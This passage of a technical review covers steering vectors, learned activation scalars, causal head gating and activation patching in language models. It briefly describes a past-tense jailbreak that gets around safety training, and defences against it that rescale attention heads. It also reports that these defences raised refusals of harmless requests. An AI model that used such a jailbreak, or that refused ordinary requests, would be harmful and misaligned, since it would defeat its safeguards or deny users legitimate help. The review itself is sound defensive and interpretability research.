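Training on one prompt constrains a vector's direction only weakly. Suppose a small increase in the first entry of an activation raises the logit difference, and small changes to the second entry don't affect it. The vectors (2, 3) and (2, −3) then work equally well, though they point in very different directions. A vector with 1,600 entries can vary in 1,599 dimensions without changing its first-order effect on the logit difference, so its final direction can depend on its random starting values. The directions might agree better with a stronger L1 penalty, which would remove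 more of the useless entries, or with training on many prompts, which would add constraints. The vectors that Cai and colleagues trained on whole tasks did resemble each other across teachers.

A steering vector's direction from a single fit is therefore poor evidence about what the model represents. The vectors' lengths better indicate where steering can change the answer, though this depends on how the vectors were trained, as an earlier experiment on larger models illustrates.

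Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, adapted models of 7 to 13 billion parameters by training steering vectors on only 3% of their attention heads. To choose the heads, they first trained scaling factors on all heads, one factor per activation entry, and kept the heads with the largest factors. They then discarded the factors and trained vectors on the chosen heads. For comparison, they also chose heads by training vectors on all heads and keeping the heads with the longest vectors. Across three models and three tasks on truthfulness and reasoning, the final accuracy was 73.4% with heads chosen by scaling factors and 69.9% with heads chosen by vector length, which was barely above the 69.4% with random heads.

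Yin and colleagues suspect that scaling factors overfit less because they can only amplify or suppress existing activations. This fits the idea that scalars are better for finding the relevant places in a model, and vectors for changing behaviour once those places are known. Stoehr and colleagues report the refitting test only for vectors, so it would help to know whether the scalars in their maps stay the same over five fits.

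### Scaling and adding in larger models

*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* tested scaling and addition separately on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding learned offsets, which are steering vectors, consistently improved performance more than learned scaling did, even though the scaling had one factor per entry and was therefore more flexible than a single scalar per activation. However, the goal was to learn tasks from 200 examples, which may require content that the model doesn't yet compute. Scaling can more easily switch the model between two answers it already represents.

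*AttentionSwitch* provides evidence on dynamic scalars in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The method rescales 20% of the attention heads to make models refuse harmful prompts more reliably. After training on 30 examples, the average refusal rate was:

| | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| No edit | 71.2% |
| Fixed scalars | 82.9% |
| Dynamic scalars | 96.6% |

With either kind of scalar, the models still answered almost 98% of ordinary requests. The advantage of dynamic scalars varied widely between models. In OpenChat-3.5, fixed scalars raised the refusal rate from 43% to 56% and dynamic ones raised it to 92%, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B both reached at least 98%. The gap in OpenChat-3.5 matches the small-model result that fixed scalars lose much of their effect because they don't depend on the input.

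Giving each entry of a head's output its own dynamic factor did not improve on one scalar per head. The model refused about the same share of harmful prompts (96.2%) and answered slightly fewer ordinary requests (95.9% compared with 97.7%). For this behaviour, at least, one scalar per head was enough if it could change with the input. The main experiments did not include an additive vector trained on the same heads with the same loss, so they don't show whether a vector would have done better.

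### Learning when to apply a vector

A scalar can also control a steering vector. The vector then supplies the direction, and a learned number determines how much of it each token receives. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method first posted in December 2025, replace an activation h with

(1 − g)h + g · T(h)

where T is any existing steering edit and g is a gate between 0 and 1. If T(h) = h + βv, this simplifies to h + gβv. With β = 2, a token with a gate of 0.05 receives 0.1v and a token with a gate of 0.9 receives 1.8v. Unlike the gates used in pruning, this one multiplies the edit and leaves the activation's own contribution intact.

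The gate is a classifier, g = σ(θ · h + b), with separate θ and b for each layer. To reduce toxic language, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones, using the average activation of each sentence. They compressed the activations to five dimensions before training to keep the classifier from overfitting to so few examples. The gate is trained on whole sentences but acts on individual tokens when the model runs. It has almost the same form as the input-dependent coefficient of Cai and colleagues, but it can be added to an existing vector.

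They tested the gate with three steering methods. For each, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations without and with the gate:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean-difference vector | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
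| Direction from a classifier | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| Trained scaling plus offset | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

The gate helped in all nine cases. Since the ungated methods could also use any strength, a constant reduction in strength can't explain the improvement. The gate leaves alone tokens that don't need steering, so the user can steer the others harder. At β = 1, the gate protected the model's abilities but slightly weakened the effect on toxicity, and the improvement came from then raising β.

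In a small demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built vectors to steer a model away from bananas, then gave it an unrelated prompt, the opening of a fairy tale. With an ungated mean-difference vector at β = 1, the story turned into a description of computer code. With the gate, it remained a story about an old man and his children, even at β = 2. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, where steering was needed, the model with the gated vector avoided the fruit but produced nonsense about text files.

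Other ways of deciding when to steer sometimes work as well as the gate. CAST, an earlier method that makes a yes-or-no decision from the prompt, reduced toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B to 11.1%, and only the gated mean-difference vector did better. Training the gate together with the edit lowered toxicity further in Gemma-2-2B, from 2.3% to as little as 0.9%, but brought no improvement in the Qwen models. The joint loss needs a penalty for changing activations on harmless text, because otherwise the gate learns to stay near 1 for every token.

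The method also depends on the classifier. If a layer's activations don't distinguish toxic from harmless text, the gate stays near 0.5, and every token receives about half of the edit, as it would with an ordinary strength setting of 0.5.

### Untested cases

The direct comparison of scalars and vectors covers only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Stoehr and colleagues expect compute to be the only obstacle to using larger models, but sparse scalars may work less well in them. Armstrong found that the ten most important heads carried a much smaller share of one effect in 70-billion-parameter models than in small ones. If a behaviour is spread over hundreds of heads, a few scalars may not be able to flip it, and the L1 penalty would discourage using more.

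The training loss covers only the model's probabilities for the next token, so it doesn't measure whether a steered model can write a coherent paragraph. Fixed scalars are tied to the positions of the training prompt, but dynamic scalars could be trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as vectors have been. Scoring the text each method produces would then show how they compare on long outputs, which the two synthetic tasks can't show.

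Stoehr and colleagues also did not train scalars at randomly chosen places. If such scalars flipped the answer just as well, a heatmap of scalars would be weak evidence of which places matter. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues come closest to this test.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) fixed the scalar at −1, which reverses a head's output. They reversed 32 heads in Mistral-7B, about 3% of the model's heads, chosen because their outputs best matched a list of toxic words. On two sets of prompts, toxic responses fell to 66% and 49% of their original number. When they reversed random heads from the same layers instead, the figures were 113% and 95%.

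This control shows that the choice of heads matters when the scalar is set in advance. Training might change that, because it can adjust the size and sign of each scalar to suit the chosen heads. For vectors, training makes a large difference. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), vectors computed from activation statistics often had no noticeable effect at random heads. But when Yin and colleagues trained vectors at random heads, average accuracy rose from 38.5% without any edit to 69.4%, a gain 89% as large as the one from their best choice of heads. It is unknown whether trained scalars can make random locations work to the same degree.

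## What do learned gates reveal about attention heads?

A gate is an activation scalar restricted to the range from 0 to 1, so it can weaken or remove a component but not amplify or reverse it. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head in a model its own gate and trained the gates together, to find out which heads a task needs rather than to change the model's answers.

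The method needs only texts that show the task done correctly, such as maths problems with worked solutions. Activation patching also needs a matched second prompt for each text, and two problems from the same maths dataset may have too little in common to fit one template.

### Two fits under opposite pressure

Switching heads off to see which ones matter began with pruning, mostly in small models or BERT, an older kind of language model. Because the goal of pruning is a smaller model, researchers can keep training the remaining weights, as *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* did. A surviving head may then learn to do what a removed head did, so the surviving heads are poor evidence about the original model. Nam and colleagues instead freeze all the weights and train only the gates.

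Each gate G multiplies one head's output just before the head writes to the residual stream. The trainable number behind it is g, with G = σ(g), which keeps G between 0 and 1. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ clip(g)

The first sum, over the texts y and their prompts x, is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second sum is over the heads. Because g is clipped to between −4 and 4, the second sum no longer moves a gate once it reaches 0.018 or 0.982.

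With λ = 0, training opens the gates of heads that help and closes the gates of heads that do harm. But a head that makes no difference has a gradient of zero, so its gate can stay near 1 just because it started there. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in three steps:

1. Fit them with λ = 0.
2. From those values, refit with λ > 0, which pushes every gate towards 1. Call the result G⁺.
3. From the same values, refit with λ < 0, which pushes every gate towards 0. Call the result G⁻.

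Suppose that opening a gate fully changes the log-probability of the correct text by c, in proportion to the gate, and that λ is 0.1 or −0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to g is then −cG(1 − G) − λ. Under pressure to close, a helpful head with c = 2 settles where 2G(1 − G) = 0.1, which gives G = 0.95. A head with c = 0 has nothing to oppose the pressure, so its gate falls to 0.02. A harmful head with c = −2 resists the pressure to open and settles at 0.05. The three scores that Nam and colleagues define then separate the heads:

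| | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation: G⁻ | Interference: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance: G⁺(1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful head | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Harmful head | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Head with no effect | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

(The irrelevance score comes from the paper's table of definitions. Its running text gives G⁻(1 − G⁺), which would be close to 0 for a head with no effect.)

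The first fit, which puts no pressure on the gates, matters because the task's pull on a gate weakens near 0. In this example, the pressure to close would shut even the helpful head if its gate started below 0.05. The first fit lets the gate open before that pressure begins.

### Checking the labels

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of them instruction-tuned. The tasks were maths problems, syntax exercises and commonsense questions. They ran each fit from ten random starting points (seeds), for 120 fits in all.

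To check the scores, they set the gates to G⁺, went through the heads in order of each score, and measured how the log-probability of the correct text changed when a head's gate was set to 0 rather than 1. Closing heads with high facilitation scores lowered the log-probability, and closing those with high irrelevance scores barely changed it. Closing those with high interference scores raised it, until no interfering heads were left. The scores therefore predict the effect of closing a head in the gated model. The test doesn't cover the unmodified model, where all the heads that the fit suppressed are active.

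Maths required more heads than the other tasks. On maths, 52.6% of heads were facilitating (a score of at least 0.5), compared with 25.6% on syntax and 27.4% on commonsense, where over 60% were irrelevant. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of maths. Besides doing maths, a model processing the maths texts also has to understand English, write out several steps and format equations, and any head that helps with these counts as facilitating.

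### Heads that change roles

These shares barely differ between models, but the heads behind them differ greatly between seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, and few had the same role in all ten. The ranges below cover the four models:

| | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one |
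|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

In the syntax results, 70% of heads facilitate in at least one fit. If every fit picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would facilitate at least once (1 − 0.744¹⁰) and practically none every time. If every fit found the same quarter, both figures would be about 25%. The observed 70% is closer to the random case. Still, 1.4% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, about 14 of 1,024, always facilitate, which is far more than chance would produce.

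Some heads have opposite roles in different fits. On syntax, the share of heads that were facilitating in at least one fit and the share that were interfering in at least one fit add up to between 119% and 129%, depending on the model, so at least 19% to 29% of heads had both roles.

Redundancy would produce this kind of instability. Suppose that a task needs either head A or head B. If training pushes gates to close, one fit may close A's gate first. The task then depends on B, so B's gate stays open. A fit from another starting point may do the opposite. A is then labeled irrelevant in the first fit and facilitating in the second, and each label is correct given the heads that remain in that fit. A head can also switch from helpful to harmful if the gate closes on another head that corrects its output.

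Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sets of heads that overlap little, each sufficient for the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, meaning that at least two different circuits preserve the model's performance to within a chosen tolerance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who search for such circuits directly by penalizing overlap between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the backup heads in GPT-2 are another reason to doubt that a task has a single circuit.

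The fitting procedure may also add instability. A gate for a head with a small effect can end up open or closed depending on its starting value, even if no alternative circuit exists. Results from patching-based methods can vary too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study by Méloux and colleagues in which circuits found by a form of attribution patching varied substantially between runs on the same dataset. If the ten sets of gates predict new text equally well, redundancy is the likelier explanation, whereas large differences would point to poor fits.

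Either way, a label from one fit supports only the claim that the head helps given which other heads that fit left open. The claim that a head facilitates in every fit is much stronger, and on syntax it holds for almost no head. It is a weak claim that a head facilitates in at least one fit, since most heads do and more fits could only raise that number. Speaking of a head's role in the task makes more sense on maths, where up to 38% of heads facilitate in every fit.

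A narrower task can give more stable roles. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model answers a question or says it doesn't know. They gated MLPs as well as heads, and replaced next-token prediction with the logit difference between the best answering token and the best abstaining token. The objective was to raise this difference on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, between 2.0% and 11.8% of components had the same role in at least eight of ten seeds. However, they had first screened the components and gated only 72 to 87 per model. Everything else stayed fully active, so fewer alternative circuits were possible.

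Even a stable label can misrepresent what a component does. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component adds 0.3 to the logit difference on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but more strongly when the model should abstain, so its gate closes and the method labels it "abstention-promoting". Their ablations show a similar mismatch. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), yet amplifying the same components up to threefold also made the models answer more often. The method had identified components that help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but these don't necessarily push the model towards answering.

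### Gates and patches compared

Nam and colleagues describe patching-based mediation analysis as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that most of the heads it flags matter but it misses many others that do. They describe gating as the reverse. If they are right, the heads that patching flags should also have high facilitation scores.

They tested this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by repeating two earlier patching studies. One used six tasks involving words, such as finding antonyms or naming a country's capital, with ten worked examples in each prompt. The corrupted prompts contained the same examples with their answers shuffled, and patching identified the heads whose clean outputs did most to restore the right answer (more than three standard deviations above the mean). The other study used abstract patterns such as ABA, as in "flow, Started, flow", and looked for heads that carry either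 the pattern or the words that fill it.

A head can be irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in the next, so Nam and colleagues fitted 10 sets of gates per word task and 20 per pattern task, and kept each head's highest facilitation score. The heads identified by patching scored higher than the other heads on both the word tasks (t(23.05) = 8.52, p < 10⁻⁸) and the pattern tasks (t(53.77) = 11.18, p < 10⁻¹⁵).

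The two methods therefore agree to a considerable extent, but measuring the precision or sensitivity of either would require an independent list of the heads that matter. Heads that only gating identifies could be real contributors that patching missed, or false positives.

How the methods work gives some reason to accept the description. Patching usually changes one head at a time, so other heads can compensate. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that patching a single head was often too weak to change the model's answer for this reason, and instead uses a learned mask to select a set of heads to patch together. When training pushes gates to close, it can also turn off the heads that would compensate, which reveals the effect of the original head. However, gating does not cancel out what prompts share, as patching with matched prompts does, so a head that only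 helps the model keep to the answer format can count as facilitating alongside one that finds the antonym.

### Separating examples from instructions

Nam and colleagues developed a contrastive version to narrow down what the heads do. It uses two forms of the same task and trains one set of gates to preserve performance on the first while destroying it on the second:

loss = loss(retain) − loss(forget)

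Here λ is negative in both terms. The two forms were the ten-example prompts from the word tasks and prompts that state the task, such as an instruction to give a word's opposite. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five of the six tasks and tested them on the sixth.

The intended damage transferred to the new task. When the gates had to disable learning from examples, accuracy on ten-example prompts for the held-out task fell to zero. When they had to disable instruction following, accuracy collapsed on prompts with instructions. How much of the other ability survived depended on the task:

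| Held-out task | Instructions still work after forgetting examples | Examples still work after forgetting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | yes | yes |
| Present to past tense | yes | yes |
| Country to capital | yes | no |
| Capitalisation | no | yes |
| Singular to plural | no (98% → 21%) | yes (98% → 92%) |
| Antonyms | no | no |

Since the gates were never trained on the held-out task, they can't have worked just by erasing the knowledge it needs. They must have affected something that tasks share when the prompt has a given form. But the two forms were not completely separated, since not every cell is "yes". Nam and colleagues suggest that some heads both work out what the task is and carry it out, so removing them damages both forms. Another possible reason is that the prompts with instructions included one example. A model that uses this example as well as the instruction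 could lose accuracy when the gates disable learning from examples.

### Scaling heads to repair a model

If a few heads cause a fault, rescaling them might fix it without retraining the whole model. The 2022 adapter (IA)³, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, rescales attention keys and values and MLP hidden activations throughout a model. More recent methods look for the responsible heads and rescale only those.

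Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, applied this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but comply when it is in the past tense. Park and colleagues used a form of attribution patching to find heads that appear in the circuits for successful attacks but not for failed ones. They then trained a fixed multiplier for each entry (channel) of these heads' outputs so that the model would refuse. In a last step, they fine-tuned the model's weights with the multipliers in place and then removed the multipliers. The table shows percentages for two of their four models:

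| | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| Heads removed | 29 | 34.7 | 65.2 |
| Heads scaled | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Scaled, then fine-tuned | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no defence | 38 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Heads removed | 34 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Heads scaled | 26 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Scaled, then fine-tuned | 19 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

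Scaling the heads stopped more attacks than removing them, but it lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 22 points. Fine-tuning restored the lost knowledge, but the models still refused more harmless requests than before. On a test built to provoke unnecessary refusals, Llama's refusal rate rose from 29% to 67%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 71%. Such large side effects suggest that the models learned to refuse more in general, although Park and colleagues call the method surgical.

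After fine-tuning, most of the original heads no longer appeared in the circuit for successful jailbreak attacks. Several of those that dropped out still distinguished past from present tense, and at least one did so slightly better than before. Even a head's well-established function therefore doesn't determine its role in a behaviour.

*AttentionSwitch*, the defence with query-dependent scalars, doesn't identify the heads in advance. It trains a selection score for each head together with the scalars, and only the 20% of heads with the highest scores are active in the edit at any time. Random noise in the scores during training lets it try different sets. With 30 training examples, the average share of harmful prompts refused across five models was:

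| | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Heads and scalars trained together | 96.6% |
| Heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure, then scaled | 94.7% |
| All heads scaled | 92.3% |

The choice of heads thus made a difference of a few percentage points, much less than the choice between fixed and query-dependent scalars. Testing a random 20% of heads would show how much of the success depends on finding the right ones. In tests that also included larger training sets, scaling only 1% of the heads gave an average refusal rate of 81.7%, compared with 98.1% for 20%. When attackers tailored their prompts to the defended model, it still refused 85% of them on average, compared with 66% for ASGuard and 59% for undefended models.

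In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted causal head gating to reduce overconfidence in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted answers to multiple-choice questions by whether they were right and whether the model was confident, then fitted gates to each group, using at most 40 questions per dataset. They used the results to rank heads that facilitate confident errors or fail to facilitate confident correct answers, and removed the top 8 or 10.

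They measured success with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident on a set of questions and gets 70% right, the gap is 0.10. On medical questions from one dataset, removing the heads gave errors of 0.037 to 0.038. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number, gave 0.056 to 0.060. On MMLU, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs in all three models. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on both sets of questions.

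The ablations cast doubt on the idea that some heads are devoted to confident errors. When Ren and colleagues removed all the heads that facilitated such errors in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU fell from about 60% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing a random set of heads of the same size lowered accuracy about as much. Many of the heads that support confident wrong answers are probably needed for the model to answer at all. The final method avoids this damage partly because Ren and colleagues tried removing from 1 to 20 heads and ruled out any number that lowered accuracy by more than 1%. Its success is therefore only limited evidence that the gates identified the cause of overconfidence.

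## Do patching scores show where to intervene?

Researchers often treat the components with the highest patching scores as the best places to attach a scalar or add a steering vector. This works best when the later edit resembles the patch, and a first-order calculation shows when it does.

### The three edits to first order

Let Y be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let g be the gradient of Y with respect to an activation h. If h changes by a small amount Δ, then Y changes by about g · Δ. At β = 1, the three edits therefore change Y by about:

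- **multiply:** α(g · h)
- **add:** g · v
- **replace:** g · (h′ − h)

Zero ablation is scaling with α = −1, so its estimated effect is −g · h.

If h = (3, 1) in the run to be edited, h′ = (3, −1) in the other run, and g = (1, 1), the patch changes the activation by (0, −2), which lowers Y by 2. The scalar's slope is g · h = 4, so α = 0.1 raises Y by 0.4 and α = −1 lowers it by 4. The first entry is 3 in both runs, so it cancels out of the patch, but it contributes 3 of the scalar's slope of 4.

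If both prompts mention Germany, for example, patching may miss an MLP that retrieves "Berlin" from that word, but scaling up the MLP would still make "Berlin" a more likely output. In the extreme case, an activation has the same value for every input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, points out that replacing such an activation with its value from another run can never affect the output, although steering there may work.

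For a steering vector, neither h nor h′ matters to first order. Among vectors of length 1, the best one points along g, and it changes Y by the length of g. The three edits can therefore favour different places, as in these four invented components:

| | h | h′ | g | Effect of patch | Slope of scalar | Best vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 4 | 1.4 |
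| B | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| C | (1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) | −3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Patching has the largest effect at C, scaling at A, and a steering vector at D.

A mean-difference steering vector is the average of h′ − h, the change that a patch makes, over many pairs of prompts. If g is similar across those pairs, g · v is about equal to the average patching effect, so patching scores should be a good guide to where such a vector will work. They should be a worse guide for scalars and for vectors trained by gradient descent, which can point in any direction.

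### When effects don't add

The calculation treats each component separately and assumes that g stays constant. Redundant components violate both assumptions. Suppose that an edit multiplies two such components by the factors a and b, and that

Y = 4 − 6 · max(0, 1 − a) · max(0, 1 − b)

Y is 4 if at least one component is intact and −2 if both are removed. Removing only one doesn't change Y, so each component gets a score of zero.

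Training the scalars together can find the pair. At β = −1 each component's factor is 1 − α, so two scalars of 0.9 give Y = 4 − 6 × 0.81 = −0.86, and the answer flips. At β = 1 both factors are above 1 and Y stays at 4. But training can fail because the slope for each scalar is proportional to the other scalar. Both start near zero, so the slopes do too, and the L1 penalty can push both scalars back to zero before the slopes grow.

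Joint training has a better chance when backups compensate only partly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this compensation for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. They patched activations from prompts without a repeated name into the clean run. One backup head contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model, but 0.31 once they had also patched the name movers. Another backup head changed sign, from −0.36 to 0.24. A list of single scores misses such changes. Training can respond to them because it recomputes every slope after each step. Stoehr and colleagues count this as an advantage of learned scalars over patching.

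The effect of patching a whole group of heads can also depend on what else the experimenter edits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is patched.

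The gradient also differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so noising and denoising can give very different scores. For one name mover, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an effect of 2.58 when they copied its clean activation into the corrupted run, but only 0.29 when they copied its corrupted activation into the clean run. They show that this gap equals

δᵀHδ_B

where δ is the change in the component's activation, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H holds the second derivatives of Y, averaged over the region between the runs. The gap is zero if the later layers respond linearly over that region, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

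The choice of prompts therefore affects whether the two directions agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each kind of score. The rankings correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only at 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. A researcher deciding where to steer should patch into the kind of run that the steering will change, because the gradient there is the relevant one.

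### Patching scores used as scalars

Stoehr and colleagues tested whether patching scores can be used to intervene on a model. They scored the attention and MLP outputs of GPT2-Small on a capital-city prompt, using activation patching, attribution patching and direct logit attribution. They then replaced the trained scalars α in h(1 + βα) with each set of scores.

The scores from activation patching and attribution patching flipped the answer, even though they weren't trained to do so. They also flipped it on a second prompt about a different country. Direct logit attribution failed on both prompts. Its scores were much larger, and large scores produce extreme edits. With a score of 10, for example, β = 1 multiplies an activation by 11 and β = −1 multiplies it by −9.

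The first-order calculation suggests why patching scores can show where to intervene. The slope of Y with respect to each scalar is g · h, so the first step of plain gradient ascent from zero would set each scalar in proportion to its slope. Attribution patching computes a similar product, but replaces h with the difference between two activations. Its scores therefore resemble the scalars after one training step, with the content shared by both prompts left out.

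However, flipping the answer is an easy test when the user can choose β. In a linear model, if two components have slopes of 2 and −1, using those slopes as scalars changes Y by β(4 + 1) = 5β. Setting both scalars to 1 changes Y by β(2 − 1) = β, so it gives the same shift when β is five times as large, even though it uses none of the information in the scores. Almost any set of scores would flip the answer at some positive or negative β. A stricter test would compare how much each set disturbs other tokens at the β where the answer just flips, with randomly shuffled scores as a control.

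For the same reason, direct logit attribution may have failed only because of the scale of its scores. Dividing them all by a constant would have the same effect as lowering β. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a fairer procedure for patching scores is to keep them fixed and learn only β. Their comparison uses one training prompt and one test prompt, so it shows that patching scores can work as scalars but not how often they do.

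### Two case studies of attention heads

Stoehr and colleagues also compared learned scalars with two earlier findings about individual heads, both times at the last token position. The first was the memory head in Pythia-1.4b (head 8 in layer 16), which Yu and colleagues had identified by direct logit attribution. When Stoehr and colleagues trained one scalar per head on the same kind of prompt, the scalars overlapped considerably with the attribution scores but also picked out heads in lower layers.

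This difference is expected, because the gradient for a scalar includes paths through later components, and direct logit attribution leaves those paths out. A head in a lower layer can therefore have a large scalar but a small direct contribution.

The second case used GPT2-Small and the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", with Google and Apple as the competing answers. Stoehr and colleagues loosely replicated attribution scores from a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues and compared them with learned scalars. Both approaches identified similar heads, including head 8 in layer 11. Agreement about this head is less informative because it is at or near the end of a 12-layer model. Few later components can pass on its effect, so its direct and total effects should be close.

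In both cases the evidence is that two heatmaps look alike. The rescaling experiment by Yu and colleagues provides further evidence in the case of the Pythia head.

### Facts that can be overwritten almost anywhere

The best-known evidence against using localisation to choose where to edit comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on one token and five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and recorded what share of the probability lost to noise this restored. A layer's tracing effect was the highest share over all tokens.

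Then they tried to overwrite each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP. For example, the edited model should place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They measured success by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99 = 0.90.

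If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a high tracing effect at a layer should be easier to overwrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the success of an edit:

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
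| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, scores vary little between facts, which leaves little variation to predict from tracing. Much of the variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from failures at the last layer.

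A wider set of experiments weakens this objection. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to predict, but the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. They got similar results with GPT2-XL, with a second set of facts, and when they measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or spilled over to related subjects.

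Tracing results were most strongly linked to editing success in the version of the task most like tracing itself, where the edited model had to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing then explained an additional 3% of the variance, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

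### Finding information and overriding it

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, but not where a change in the weights would best alter the model's output. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. An edit at one layer might then override what five or ten other layers contribute.

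The first-order calculation supports this distinction. ROME adds a matrix of the form uwᵀ to an MLP's output matrix. When the input to that matrix is k, the MLP's output changes by u(w · k). On any one prompt, this change is a steering vector with direction u, and its estimated effect is (g · u)(w · k). This expression does not contain the layer's original output h. Since ROME can choose u freely, its success should depend much more on how sensitive the answer is to the layer than on whether the layer originally held the fact.

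The result also concerns differences between facts, and does not settle whether tracing is useful on average. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing drew attention to MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and that ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues got the same result when they localised facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise, so the distortions that Zhang and Nanda found with noise in causal tracing can't fully explain it. Hase and colleagues did not test matched prompts.

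A component can also matter during a run even if its own weights don't contain what training added. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, argue that some components only collect or amplify signals from earlier ones. To distinguish these from components that do contain what training added, they take a model trained to follow instructions and copy one component's weights into the base model, keeping the input the same.

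They build a mean-difference vector from prompts with and without an instruction, then measure how similar the activation at a chosen layer is to this vector. The score is the share of the gap in similarity between the two models that the copied weights close. They compare it with the score from copying the component's activation instead. A component that only passes on a signal should score high when they copy its activation and low when they copy its weights.

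Sun and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which early-layer components appear to be the source of the signal, middle-layer attention heads gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. If this is right, activation patching could correctly identify a middle-layer head as important even though an earlier layer would be a better place to change the weights. The method only finds weights that differ between the two models being compared, so it can't locate abilities they share.

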